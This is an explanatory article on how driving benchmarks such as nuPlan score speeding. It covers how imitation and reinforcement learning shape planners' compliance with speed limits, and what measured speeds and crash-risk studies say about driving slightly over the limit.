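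The planner's speeding seems to be a side effect of other difficulties. It gives the speed limit lower priority than safety and may exceed the limit when necessary. Its losses on the speed rule and on two rules about leaving the road came mostly in the scenes where it strayed furthest from the human's path. In the half of the scenes where it stayed closest, the average loss on these three rules was zero. The researchers attribute the losses to brief recoveries in the hardest scenes.

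The human's high mark has a different explanation, most likely the reference limit. The evaluator inferred limits from the type of lane instead of using posted limits. Lane type can distinguish a freeway from a city street, but not a 30 mph street from a 35 mph one. If the inferred limit for city streets were 35 mph, a person driving at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone would get full marks. The mark of 99.50 suggests that people rarely drove faster than the inferred limits.

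The evaluator also allows a tolerance of 0.8 m/s, or about 1.8 mph, before it counts a violation. A driver who stays 1.5 mph over the limit would therefore lose nothing here, but would lose 30 per cent of the speed-limit sub-score under nuPlan's formula. Above the tolerance, the size of the excess makes no difference, so driving 3 mph over the limit counts the same as driving 20 mph over.

The drivers may also differ. Karnchanachari and colleagues list Waymo's recordings among those that mix manual and automated driving. Waymo's software may therefore have been driving in some of the "human" logs, which would help explain why speeding is so rare in them.

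The experiments differ in all these respects, so the Waymo result is not evidence that people speed less than planners. It does show that whether human drivers or planners score better on speed can depend on where the limit comes from. Researchers could separate the causes by scoring the same Waymo scenes against posted limits, which the maps contain for many lanes.

### Is the rule wrong, or was the driver?

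A human log can score below 100 because the rule penalises good driving, because the person drove badly, or because the data or simulation contains errors. Errors are the likeliest explanation for the points lost on some of nuPlan's checks, such as collisions. Log replay's collision score of 98.76 means that it caused a collision in at least 14 of the 1,090 scenes, which contain only about four and a half hours of driving. Motional's drivers can't have crashed that often, so most of these collisions must come from errors such as slightly oversized boxes around vehicles.

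In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into nuPlan scenes and replayed one recorded driver in each. They treated a scene as faulty data and discarded it if the replay caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress, but not if the driver was speeding. That makes sense, because people do speed, so a replay above the limit is not a sign of broken data as an impossible crash is.

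Song, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveCritic* that the rule is wrong. They studied the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes its scenes from nuPlan's recordings and scores trajectories of about four seconds. Trained operators drove the cars, so the human trajectories should score perfectly if the rules matched expert judgement, but they averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1.

NAVSIM's score has no speed-limit term, so speeding can't be why the human drivers lost points. They lost them mainly for progress, lane keeping and comfort. Their progress score was 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.99 in nuPlan. The two benchmarks use different scenes and also measure progress differently, because NAVSIM compares the driver's distance with PDM-Closed's, while nuPlan compares it with the human's own.

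Song and colleagues tested whether the drivers deserved their low scores by pairing human trajectories with alternatives and having one of the researchers choose the better trajectory in each pair. In 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, the researcher preferred the human trajectory 92 per cent of the time. Many of the drivers, for example, had briefly moved aside to pass a stopped vehicle and scored zero for lane keeping. In 503 pairs where the human had made little progress, the researcher preferred the human trajectory only 60 per cent of the time.

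These results support the complaint about the lane-keeping rule, but they undermine the premise that an expert should score perfectly. In two fifths of the progress pairs, the annotator thought the alternative was better than the expert's driving. The evidence is limited because only one person judged the pairs, which were chosen because the rules seemed likely to fail on them, and the researchers removed pairs that were too ambiguous to judge.

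Speeding differs from the lane-keeping cases, where the stopped vehicle that justified moving aside is visible in the scene. A driver doing 33 mph on an open 30 mph street usually has no such reason, only habit or the pace of the traffic. If the map is correct, the speed-limit term has measured a real legal violation by the human driver. The driver's training doesn't change that, because Motional's reported instructions didn't mention the limit.

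The violation may still have been harmless, and the rule may give it too much weight. The human's low mark can't show whether that is so, and adjusting the rule until human drivers pass would only hide the question. nuPlan's comfort limits, for example, come from expert driving, so the human log's comfort score of 99.27 mostly reflects how the limits were set. Canevaro and colleagues went further when they adapted nuPlan's thresholds to their European scenes, raising the distance a car may stray off the road from 0.3 metres to 3 metres, about the width of a lane. A speed tolerance chosen in the same way would give the human log nearly full marks whether or not the extra speed was dangerous.

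## What the penalty does to planners trained on human driving

The speed-limit term barely changes the ranking, but it matters more when developers use a score like nuPlan's as a training target. When a planner first learns to drive by copying people, adding a speeding penalty later in training removes most of the speeding it picked up.

### How a planner picks up speeding

The planner Plan-R1 learned in two stages, the first by pure imitation. Its developers cut recorded trajectories into half-second movements and grouped them into 1,024 typical movements. A neural network then learned, using a million examples, to predict each road user's next movement from the map, the traffic and everyone's movements so far. Training raises the probability the network assigns to what the recorded driver did next. If that driver held 33 mph on a 30 mph street, training treats a movement of about 7.4 metres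 as correct and the 6.7 metres a car would cover at the limit as an error.

A network trained on human driving learns in large part to continue the car's current motion. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, a small network that received only the car's current state scored 69 out of 100 in open loop, against 38 for a rule-based planner that followed the lane and the car ahead. A planner that starts a test at the human's 33 mph will therefore tend to stay at that speed.

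*Plan-R1* found speeding in over 10 per cent of nuPlan's training scenes, so a network trained on these recordings has many examples of it to copy. In the paper's example, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner copied a speeding driver, while Plan-R1 stayed within the limit after its second stage of training. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general problem that an algorithm that makes no allowance for an expert's mistakes reproduces them, and so cannot outperform the expert.

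One chosen scene can't show how often this happens, but average scores suggest that planners copy only some of drivers' speeding. When Zhu and colleagues ran the imitation-only version of Plan-R1 on Val14, it scored 98.0 for speed, while the human log scores about 96.5. The most likely explanation is that the planner always chooses the most probable next movement, so it speeds where most drivers do but rarely where only one in ten does.

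### Adding a reward for keeping to the limit

Plan-R1's second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries out different actions and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each of 100,000 scenes, the planner generates four possible futures. A frozen copy of the imitation model moves the other road users, so they respond to the planner roughly as people would. Each future then earns a reward:

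reward = safety checks × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 2 × speed limit + 1 × progress) ÷ 10

The safety checks reduce the reward to zero if the car leaves the road or hits anything. The speed-limit part uses nuPlan's formula, but speed has twice the weight of progress here, whereas in nuPlan it has slightly less weight than progress. On the 30 mph street, copying the human's 33 mph lowers the reward by 0.12, and holding 30 lowers it by about 0.01. Copying loses about thirteen times as much reward as obeying the limit. The incentive to obey was already strong under nuPlan's weights, where copying lost about five times as much.

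The algorithm compares the four futures and makes the movements in the better ones more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. If all four exceed the limit by the same amount, the speed-limit term has no effect on what the planner learns, so at least one must be slower than the others for the planner to learn to slow down. A further penalty for moving far from the imitation model is meant to keep the driving human-like in other respects.

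Another option is to include the human driver's actions in the reward. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) reward a planner for following rules adapted from the UK Highway Code and subtract the squared difference between the planner's throttle and steering and those of the human expert. The two parts conflict where the expert drove too fast, but the rule should usually outweigh the expert's example. Breaking one of three applicable rules lowers the reward by about 0.68, while a throttle setting 0.2 away from the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers it by only 0.04. Training raised overall compliance with the rules on speed, following distance and priority from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. However, the evaluation only projected each action a short way ahead, and the planner never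 drove through a whole scene.

### What the reward changed

*Plan-R1* tests each part of its method by removing it. The results below come from a small nuPlan test set with non-reactive traffic. "Standard" is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm first developed to train language models in mathematical reasoning, and "modified" is *Plan-R1*'s version.

| Training | Speed limit | Progress | Collisions | Time to collision | Overall |
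|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 91.64 | 94.83 | 90.04 | 85.61 |
| Imitation, then standard | 99.65 | 94.11 | 93.87 | 91.57 | 88.65 |
| Imitation, then modified | 99.45 | 91.94 | 97.32 | 95.02 | 91.23 |
| Modified, no speed reward | 92.29 | 98.02 | 94.83 | 92.29 | 90.04 |
| Modified, no progress reward | 99.69 | 68.95 | 97.70 | 95.79 | 80.01 |

With the modified algorithm, the speed-limit sub-score rises from 96.57 to 99.45, which corresponds to a fall in average excess over the limit from about 0.17 to 0.03 mph. Progress is no lower than with imitation alone. Better compliance with the limit accounts for only about 0.7 of the 5.6 points gained overall, and most of the rest comes from fewer collisions, fewer departures from the road and longer times to collision.

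The standard algorithm, GRPO, did slightly better on speed and clearly better on progress, but its collision score fell by 0.96 points. *Plan-R1* attributes the drop to how GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the four futures from each future's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Dividing this way gives small differences in a safe scene as much weight as a crash in a dangerous one.

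Suppose, to simplify, that each future gets a single reward. In a safe scene, two futures keep to the limit and get 1.00, while two average half a mile per hour over it and get 0.98. After the division, they count as +1 and −1. In a dangerous scene, three futures get 1.00 and the fourth hits a car and gets 0. The first three count as +0.58 each and the crash as −1.73. Half a mile per hour of speeding now counts more than half as much as a collision, although its effect on the raw reward was fifty times smaller. In addition, nearly 80 per cent of the groups of futures contained no safety violation after the imitation stage, so small improvements in speed, comfort and progress dominated the training.

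The modified algorithm divides every group by the same constant, 0.1 in these experiments. The speeding futures in the example then count as −0.1 and the crash as −7.5, so the crash weighs 75 times as much. According to *Plan-R1*, the change cut the share of groups containing a safety violation from 6.7 to 4.7 per cent.

So a speed reward can compete with safety even when the formula gives safety absolute priority, because both influence the same network through the same updates. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since the same distortion also favours comfort and progress. The collision score also fell by only 0.96 points. The pass-or-fail scores in these results are all consistent with a test set of 261 scenes, where that drop would mean two or three extra collisions. The argument about scaling is mathematically convincing, but this drop alone is weak evidence for it.

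Removing the speed reward raises progress to 98.02 but lowers the collision score by about 2.5 points, which doesn't support the idea that obeying the limit makes a planner less safe. The speed-limit sub-score drops to 92.29, well below that of the imitation-only planner, so the progress reward encouraged some of this speeding and not all of it was copied from people. Removing the progress reward instead produces an excellent speed score, but that score means little because the planner covers so little ground.

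Some of the extra collisions may be artifacts of the simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* warns that in nuPlan, objects can appear abruptly in front of a car that gets ahead of the recorded human driver. Replayed traffic also doesn't react to the car. Both problems are more likely to affect a faster planner.

### Does the improvement hold up?

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the imitation-only and final versions of Plan-R1 on Val14, which has about four times as many scenes. With non-reactive traffic, the speed-limit sub-score rose from 98.0 to 99.6 and progress from 90.8 to 92.3. The collision score fell from 95.6 to 95.3, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and time to collision barely changed. With reactive traffic, the speed-limit sub-score again clearly improved, with no clear change in collisions. The final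 version left the road less often in both settings. The effect on speeding is well supported, but the fall in collisions that *Plan-R1* reports may be specific to its smaller test set.

The improvement in speed is also the least surprising result, because the training reward and the test use the same formula. Zhu and colleagues argue that a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving once developers have trained a planner to raise it. They found planners whose gains from reinforcement learning depended on how the simulator carried out their plans. One of them, Qwen-Drive, improved by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a controller followed its plans, but got worse by 0.388 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. In an earlier run that also moved the car exactly as planned, Qwen-Drive finished more than 2 m/s (4.5 mph) above its starting speed in 249 of 287 scenes, compared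 with 26 before reinforcement learning. Its training reward had no speed-limit term, but nobody has tested whether one would have prevented this.

### Building the limit into the planner

Some planners need no penalty because the limit is part of their design. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that considers five target speeds up to the limit, sets its acceleration with this formula:

acceleration = 1.5 m/s² × (1 − (speed ÷ target speed)¹⁰ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²)

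On an empty road, the acceleration shrinks to zero as the car approaches its target speed and becomes negative above it. If a test starts at 33 mph on the 30 mph street, the car brakes at about 2.4 m/s² and loses roughly three quarters of the excess in the first second. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues write in *Predictive Driver Model* that the planner can't compare its progress with the human's because it doesn't have the human's future movements while driving. It compares its candidates with one another, so the human's speed doesn't influence its choice.

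TreeIRL, a planner that Motional has tested on public roads, treats the speed limit as a target. It first searches through sequences of small changes in acceleration over the next eight seconds and keeps up to 100 promising candidates. The search adds a penalty of 0.1 for every metre per second the car is above or below the limit, and gives a bonus of 0.2 within 0.5 m/s of it. On a 30 mph street, driving at 33 mph is penalised as much as driving at 27, and 31 mph still earns the bonus. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like candidate.

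This design allows speeding at both steps, and the planner does speed. On a scale from 0 (no violations) to 1 (significant violations), *TreeIRL* reports a score of 0.20 in nuPlan scenes, against 0.09 for a simple rule-driven planner. The search alone scored 0.28, so choosing the most human-like candidate reduced speeding. In a more detailed simulator, that choice increased speeding, from 3.8 seconds above the limit in each 30-second test with the search alone to 5.0 seconds with the full planner. The cost formula seems to cause much of the speeding, and the preference for human-like driving can increase or reduce it.

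Heavy use of reinforcement learning does not guarantee perfect compliance either. On Val14 with non-reactive traffic, DriveRL, a planner described in *DriveZero* (2026), scores lower than Plan-R1 for speed (98.80 against 99.6) but higher for progress (96.30 against 92.3).

### Is speeding in the data a defect?

*Plan-R1* calls speeding an "undesirable" pattern and groups it with uncomfortable manoeuvres and dangerously short times to collision. The other two are faults by almost any standard, while speeding is a fault by the legal standard. The 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how serious the speeding was, because *Plan-R1* gives no minimum excess for a scene to count. It may include a driver who was briefly 1 mph over the limit.

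The paper argues for rule-based rewards over human judgements of driving because rules provide "consistent and unbiased supervision". The rules are consistent, since the same excess always earns the same penalty, but the developers chose to give speed twice the weight of progress and to allow no tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 mph, much of the "undesirable" speeding might have gone unpenalised.

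A developer who needs a car to obey the law has good reason to remove speeding even if it isn't dangerous, and these experiments show that doing so need not reduce progress below what imitation achieves. They provide much less evidence about safety. nuPlan's collision check ignores how hard the car hits another vehicle, so it can't show whether slower driving makes crashes less severe. It also ignores rear-end hits on the tested car, one of the risks of driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic. *Plan-R1* tested its planner only in simulation and calls for rigorous validation before anyone uses it on the road.

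*TreeIRL* gives a further reason for caution, because the planner that kept to the limit best in simulation was not the one that safety drivers trusted most on the road. In the detailed simulator, TreeIRL spent more time above the limit than the three planners it was compared with, and DriveIRL-Safe spent the least, at 2.1 seconds. On public roads in Las Vegas, safety drivers took over from TreeIRL once every 17.9 miles because they judged its driving unsafe, and from DriveIRL-Safe once every 6.8 miles. This doesn't show that speeding is harmless, since the planners differ in many other ways, such as how abruptly they brake, and the road results don't include speeding.

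## How fast people drive, and what a small excess does to crash risk

nuPlan's simulations can't show how much harm a few extra miles per hour do, so the evidence has to come from real roads.

### Measured speeds

Officials usually measure speed where nothing forces drivers to slow down. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) come from automatic counters placed away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras. In the United States, the *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, summarises roadside measurements from 2015 on freeways, arterials (main through roads) and collectors (the roads that feed them).

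*Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025) measured vehicle speeds on city streets using the sensors on Waymo's driverless taxis over two dry weekdays in September 2024. It included only oncoming vehicles, because a taxi that keeps to the limit can slow the cars behind it, and excluded stretches of road where traffic was slow.

| Roads | Over the limit | Over by 10 mph or more |
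|---|---|---|
| Britain, 30 mph roads (cars) | 43% | 4% |
| Britain, 60 mph single carriageways (cars) | 9% | 1% |
| Britain, motorways (cars) | 44% | 7% |
| US freeways | 68% | 16–19% |
| US arterials | 56% | 16–19% |
| US collectors | 58% | 16–19% |
| San Francisco and Phoenix, 25–45 mph streets | 33–49% | 2–8% |

Most drivers on main roads in America speed. Speeding is also common on city streets, but at any given moment most drivers there are within the limit. On roads with a 30 mph limit, the average car does 30 mph in Britain, 28.1 mph in San Francisco and 29.9 mph in Phoenix. A person driving at 33 mph on these roads is therefore faster than typical traffic. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one driver in five in San Francisco and one in three in Phoenix exceeds 33 mph.

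These figures overstate how much of a journey people spend speeding, since journeys include queues and junctions. That would help explain why *Plan-R1* found speeding in only about a tenth of nuPlan's training scenes. Motional's drivers may also have sped less because they were at work. On British 30 mph roads, only 19 to 25 per cent of buses, whose drivers are also working, exceed the limit.

Most speeding on city streets can fairly be called slight. On British 30 mph roads, nine in ten speeding cars are less than 10 mph over the limit. On San Francisco's 30 mph roads, 38 per cent of vehicles exceeded the limit and a little over 12 per cent exceeded it by more than 5 mph. About two thirds of speeders there were therefore within 5 mph of the limit, compared with only about half in Phoenix. In the national American survey, between a quarter and a third of speeders were at least 10 mph over.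 Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023), an earlier study in the same two cities, recorded one vehicle doing 59 mph on a 30 mph road.

British drivers speed more when there is less traffic, even though people often explain a small excess as keeping pace with traffic. On 30 mph roads, 42 per cent of cars exceed the limit by day and 56 per cent at night. The overall share fell from 51 per cent in 2018 to 43 per cent in 2024.

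Surveys of drivers measure how many people admit to speeding at all, not how much of their driving is above the limit. According to Road Safety GB's *Number of drivers given points for speeding at its highest* (2026), 61 per cent of British respondents said they had broken a 30 mph limit in the past year. That seems low, given that 43 per cent of cars are over the limit at a typical counter. In the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents said they speed on main highways at least some of the time.

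### How drivers' speeds shape the limit

Speed limits partly reflect typical behaviour, because traffic engineers often consider how fast people already drive when they set them. In the traditional American method, engineers measure the speeds of free-flowing traffic, find the 85th-percentile speed, which 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit near it, rounded to a multiple of 5 mph. The reasoning is that most people choose a sensible speed for the road, and that a limit far below it would make ordinary drivers offenders without slowing them much. Even a limit set exactly at the 85th-percentile speed leaves 15 per cent of drivers above it unless they slow down.

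Many limits are set in other ways. A state or city may set a default, such as 25 mph on streets with no posted limit, without surveying each street. The 2023 edition of the federal manual on traffic signs also lists other factors for engineers to weigh, such as pedestrians and crash history. British engineers give more weight to the average speed. The Department for Transport advises that 20 mph limits work best where there are speed bumps or similar measures, or where traffic already averages under 24 mph. Its counters in 20 mph zones are mostly on faster through roads, where 76 per cent of cars exceed the limit.

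Drivers also go faster when limits rise, so the 85 per cent method can push both speeds and limits upwards. Campolettano and colleagues cite three Texas freeways where the limit rose from 55 to 70 mph. Within a year, the share of cars doing more than 70 grew from 15 to about 50 per cent. A new survey on such a road would support a higher limit than the previous survey did. The Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed*, a review of American practice written after Congress abolished the national maximum limit in 1995, notes that most states had already raised their limits.

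In San Francisco and Phoenix, the 85th-percentile speed was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above the posted limit. On Phoenix's 30 mph roads it was about 37 mph, so an engineer who applied the traditional method there would probably post a limit of 35 mph. A driver at 33 mph would then be within the law, and nuPlan's speed-limit sub-score would rise from 0.40 to 1. If the city cut the limit to 25 mph instead, the sub-score would be zero. Driving at 33 mph on that street would be equally dangerous under all three limits, so the amount by which a driver exceeds the limit is an imperfect measure of danger.

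### What the police leave unpunished

Police forces commonly ignore small excesses. Guidance from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council suggests acting at 10 per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, though officers may act at lower speeds. California's speed cameras issue fines only from 11 mph over the limit. A tolerance allows for errors in speedometers and detectors and saves police and court time for worse offences, but it does not change the limit. The driver at 33 mph would probably not be fined under either system, but nuPlan would still penalise them.

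Streetsblog SF's opinion piece *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) argues that "an enforcement norm has become a behavioral norm", and says Americans expect a ticket at about 10 mph over the limit. Measured speeds support this only in part. In San Francisco and Phoenix, only 10 to 23 per cent of drivers were more than 5 mph over the limit. Many more would be if most drivers aimed just below the speed at which they expect a ticket.

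Cameras provide stronger evidence that enforcement affects behaviour. San Francisco switched on its first speed cameras in March 2025, and a year later the city reported an 80% decline in speeding (City of San Francisco, *Mayor Lurie Celebrates 80% Decline in Speeding*). The city had measured speeds at all 33 sites with rubber tubes across the road before the cameras went in, and repeated the measurements every quarter (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The comparison covers only those sites, and the cameras fine only drivers who exceed the limit by at least 11 mph, so drivers a few mph over have little reason to slow down.

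British drivers get mixed messages about slightly exceeding the limit. THINK!'s *Speed. Check it or regret it*, a government campaign from October 2026, warns young men against "creeping a few miles per hour above the limit", but under the police guidance this would mostly go unpunished.

### Average speed and deaths

Crash records alone can't show how dangerous it is to exceed the limit slightly. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2025) classes 28 per cent of America's fatal crashes in 2023 as speeding-related, but the category includes racing and driving too fast for the conditions, which a driver can do below the limit. It doesn't distinguish 3 mph over the limit from 40 mph over, and it can include crashes that would have happened at a lower speed.

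A better method is to observe what happens to crashes when the average speed on a road changes. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson used limit changes in Sweden to develop the power model, which he set out in full in 2004:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)ⁿ

The exponent n is larger for more serious crashes. Nilsson's values are 2 for all crashes with injuries, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure someone, and 4 for fatal ones. Suppose the average speed on a street rises by 5 per cent, from 30 mph to 31.5.

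| Crashes | Exponent | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with injuries | 2 | 1.05² = 1.10 | 10% |
| Fatal or serious | 3 | 1.05³ = 1.16 | 16% |
| Fatal | 4 | 1.05⁴ = 1.22 | 22% |

In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik re-estimated the exponents from many more studies and found smaller ones in towns. For fatal crashes he put n at about 2.6 on urban roads and 4.1 on rural roads, so the 5 per cent rise in speed increases fatal crashes by 14 per cent on urban roads and 22 per cent on rural ones. For all injury crashes, his exponents of 1.2 and 1.6 give increases of 6 and 8 per cent. The urban estimate for fatal crashes is very uncertain because few people die on any one town street.

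Elvik later proposed an exponential model, in which the effect depends on how many kilometres per hour the average changes by, instead of the percentage:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = e^(β × change in mean speed)

Campolettano and colleagues give Elvik's values of β as 0.08 for fatal injuries, 0.06 for serious and 0.04 for slight ones. With these values, the power and exponential models agree closely at around 50 km/h (31 mph), where a rise in average speed from 30 to 31.5 mph means about 21 per cent more fatal crashes. They differ on faster roads. If average speed rises by 5 per cent from 60 mph, the power model with Nilsson's exponent still predicts 22 per cent more fatal crashes, but the exponential model predicts 47 per cent more. Elvik and his co-workers preferred the exponential model because it fitted data from fast roads better.

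Campolettano and two colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, used this model to estimate the effect of everyone in the two cities driving at the speeds Waymo's cars do. They divided human speeds into 12 bands, gave each band a risk from Elvik's formula and then replaced the human speeds with those of Waymo's cars. They estimated that deaths on the streets they studied would fall by 30 per cent, saving 82 lives a year, or one for every 164 million miles driven in San Francisco and every 196 million in Phoenix.

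Their figures for San Francisco's 30 mph roads separate slight from serious speeding. About 13 per cent of vehicles were travelling at 31 to 34 mph, and about as many were going faster. Under the model, slowing the first group to 30 mph would prevent about 5 per cent of fatal crashes, and slowing the second would prevent about 26 per cent. Small excesses therefore do measurable harm in this model, but most of the benefit of compliance comes from stopping the larger ones.

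This calculation assumes that a formula fitted to changes in average speed also holds for differences between individual cars. It may not, because people who drive at 40 in a 30 mph zone may also be less attentive or more aggressive. Waymo's cars also averaged 1.5 mph less than human drivers on these roads, and drivers who merely stopped speeding wouldn't all slow down that much. A Swedish study by Anna Vadeby, which Campolettano and colleagues cite, modelled the effect of slowing only the speeders. Using only the change in average speed, it predicted 20 per cent fewer deaths.

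Cities that lowered their limits provide a partial check. Campolettano and colleagues report that after Seattle cut limits by 5 mph, the odds that a crash injured someone fell by 17 per cent downtown. They also fell by 7 per cent elsewhere, but that could have been chance. New York streets whose limit dropped from 30 to 25 mph had 39 per cent fewer injuries than others. This difference seems too large for lower speeds alone to explain. Using Elvik's coefficient for slight injuries, average speed would have had to fall by almost 8 mph, more than the limit did. New York was also redesigning streets and adding speed cameras in those years.

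### The risk to an individual driver

A change in average speed involves every driver on the road, not just the driver going 33 mph. Case-control studies fit that driver's situation better because they compare individual cars that crashed with similar cars that did not.

In the best-known of these studies, Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide looked in 1997 at streets with a 60 km/h (37 mph) limit. They investigated 151 cars in crashes that sent someone to hospital, and used skid marks, damage and other evidence to work out each car's speed before the driver braked. For every crashed car, they measured the speeds of four others passing the same spot in the same direction at the same time of day and week. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. A later reanalysis estimated that the risk at 65 km/h, only 3 mph over the limit, was about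 1.8 times the risk at 60. Cars below the limit had no higher risk than cars at it.

The estimate for small excesses is imprecise, partly because it is based on so few crashes. Reconstructing a crashed car's speed from wreckage also introduces errors of several kilometres per hour, while roadside devices measured the other cars accurately. Random errors spread out the crashed cars' speeds and can exaggerate the risk at high speeds, where few ordinary cars travel. Drivers who speed may also take other risks. The true effect of an extra 3 mph could well be smaller than the estimate, but it is in the same direction as in the studies of average speed.

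A braking calculation shows how such a small difference could matter. In an example from Waymo, drivers react after 0.7 seconds, then brake hard, at 0.6 g. A car at 30 mph stops in 86 feet, just in front of an obstacle. A car at 35 mph is still going 20.8 mph at that point, because it travels further before braking begins and then has more speed to lose. By the same formula, a car at 33 mph hits the obstacle at 16 mph and would need 100 feet to stop.

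The example makes the difference look as large as possible because it puts the obstacle exactly where the slower car can stop. If a child steps out more than 100 feet ahead, both cars stop in time. At 60 feet, both hit the child, the slower car at about 22 mph and the faster one at about 27 mph. The extra 3 mph turns a miss into a collision only if the child steps out in the 14 feet between the two stopping distances, but it makes any closer collision worse.

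The added harm from a faster impact depends on who is hit. Campolettano and colleagues estimate a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 22 per cent when struck at 30 mph and 45 per cent at 40 mph. A cyclist's risk rises from 9 to 22 per cent over the same range. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) quotes figures from the AAA Foundation, an American motoring charity, that put a pedestrian's risk of death twice as high at 30 mph as at 20, and over five times as high at 40.

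According to Waymo, the odds of death or serious injury double with every 7 mph of impact speed. Applying this rule to the 22 per cent risk at 30 mph gives about 28 per cent at 33 mph. It also gives 43 per cent at 40 mph, close to the published 45 per cent. These risks assume that the car does not brake before hitting the pedestrian.

People inside cars are better protected. When two cars collide head-on, each travelling at 30 mph, their occupants face a 9 per cent risk of serious injury. If one of the cars is travelling at 40 mph, the risk is 18 per cent.

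### Does driving slower than others cause crashes?

The main argument for keeping pace with traffic is that differences in speed cause crashes, so a car that holds 30 mph among others at 33 may be more dangerous than they are. The most famous evidence for this is a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads, which compared crash reports for about 10,000 drivers with speeds measured on 600 miles of main rural highway. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for cars going somewhat faster than average and higher for those going much slower or much faster. Julie Cirillo found a similar curve on Interstate highways in 1968.

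In 1985 the economist Charles Lave added evidence by comparing American states. Death rates rose with the spread of speeds on a state's roads but had no clear link to the average speed. Many engineers concluded that limits should keep drivers at similar speeds, even if those speeds are slightly higher. This is also part of the case for the 85 per cent method, since Solomon's safest drivers travelled near the 85th-percentile speed.

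There is also a plausible mechanism. Ezra Hauer showed in 1971 that a car is involved in the fewest overtakings, whether passing or being passed, when it travels at the median speed. If a car does 30 mph on a road where everyone else does 33, with ten cars to the mile, about 30 cars an hour will catch up with it and have to slow down or pass. If it also did 33 mph, no cars would catch up with it.

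Later researchers found serious problems with Solomon's curve. Many of the slow cars in the crash reports were turning or stopping rather than travelling slowly by choice. When West and Dunn (1971) measured speeds with detectors in the road and excluded turning vehicles, most of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. Solomon also relied largely on drivers' and police officers' estimates of speed before the crash. White and Nelson (1970) showed that random errors in such estimates can produce a U-shaped curve even when the true risk is the same at every speed. The errors move some crashes to very low and very high speeds, where there is little traffic, and so inflate the crash rate at those speeds.

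Statistics like Lave's, which link a wider spread of speeds to more deaths, can arise even if slow cars endanger nobody, as Gary Davis pointed out in 2002. If a car's risk rises more and more steeply with its own speed, a wider spread around the same average raises the total number of crashes, because the fastest cars add more risk than the slowest remove. Campolettano and colleagues' model, which includes no effect of one car's speed on another's, shows the size of this effect. On San Francisco's 30 mph roads, it gives about 29 per cent more fatal crashes with drivers' varied speeds than if everyone drove at the average of 28.1 mph.

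Case-control evidence from faster roads also suggests that slow drivers are not at special risk. In a 2001 study of rural roads in South Australia, Kloeden and colleagues found that driving 10 km/h above the average speed about doubled the risk of an injury crash, but they found no increase in risk for driving below the average. They studied cars that were travelling freely, which avoids the problem of turning vehicles.

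Hauer's mechanism holds despite these objections, but on many streets it is a reason to drive at the limit. The calculation above assumed that everyone else was doing 33 mph, but drivers in San Francisco average 28.1 mph on a 30 mph road. Given the spread of speeds measured there, and enough lanes for cars to pass freely, a car at 33 mph would be involved in about 25 per cent more overtakings than one at 30 mph. In Phoenix the figure is about 9 per cent. The argument for keeping pace with traffic is strongest on American freeways, where 68 per cent of vehicles exceed the limit.

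### Automated cars struck from behind

Automated cars that keep to the limit are a more direct test, since a driver behind who expects them to go faster might run into them. An early study, Goodall's (2021) *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that test cars in California were struck from behind in 73 per cent of their crashes in automated mode. They were struck 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human drivers whose cars carried recording equipment. Both rates include minor bumps that nobody would report to the police. The gap was smaller for urban driving alone.

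Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crashes over about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars, up to the end of 2024, with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It counted only the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
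|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Ran into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Sideswipe | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower |

Waymo's cars were struck from behind only 13 times in two-vehicle crashes, so the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 65 per cent lower than human drivers' to 3 per cent higher, which makes a large increase unlikely. Sideswipes, which impatient drivers might cause by cutting past a slower car, were clearly rarer. However, the two groups drove on different mixes of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

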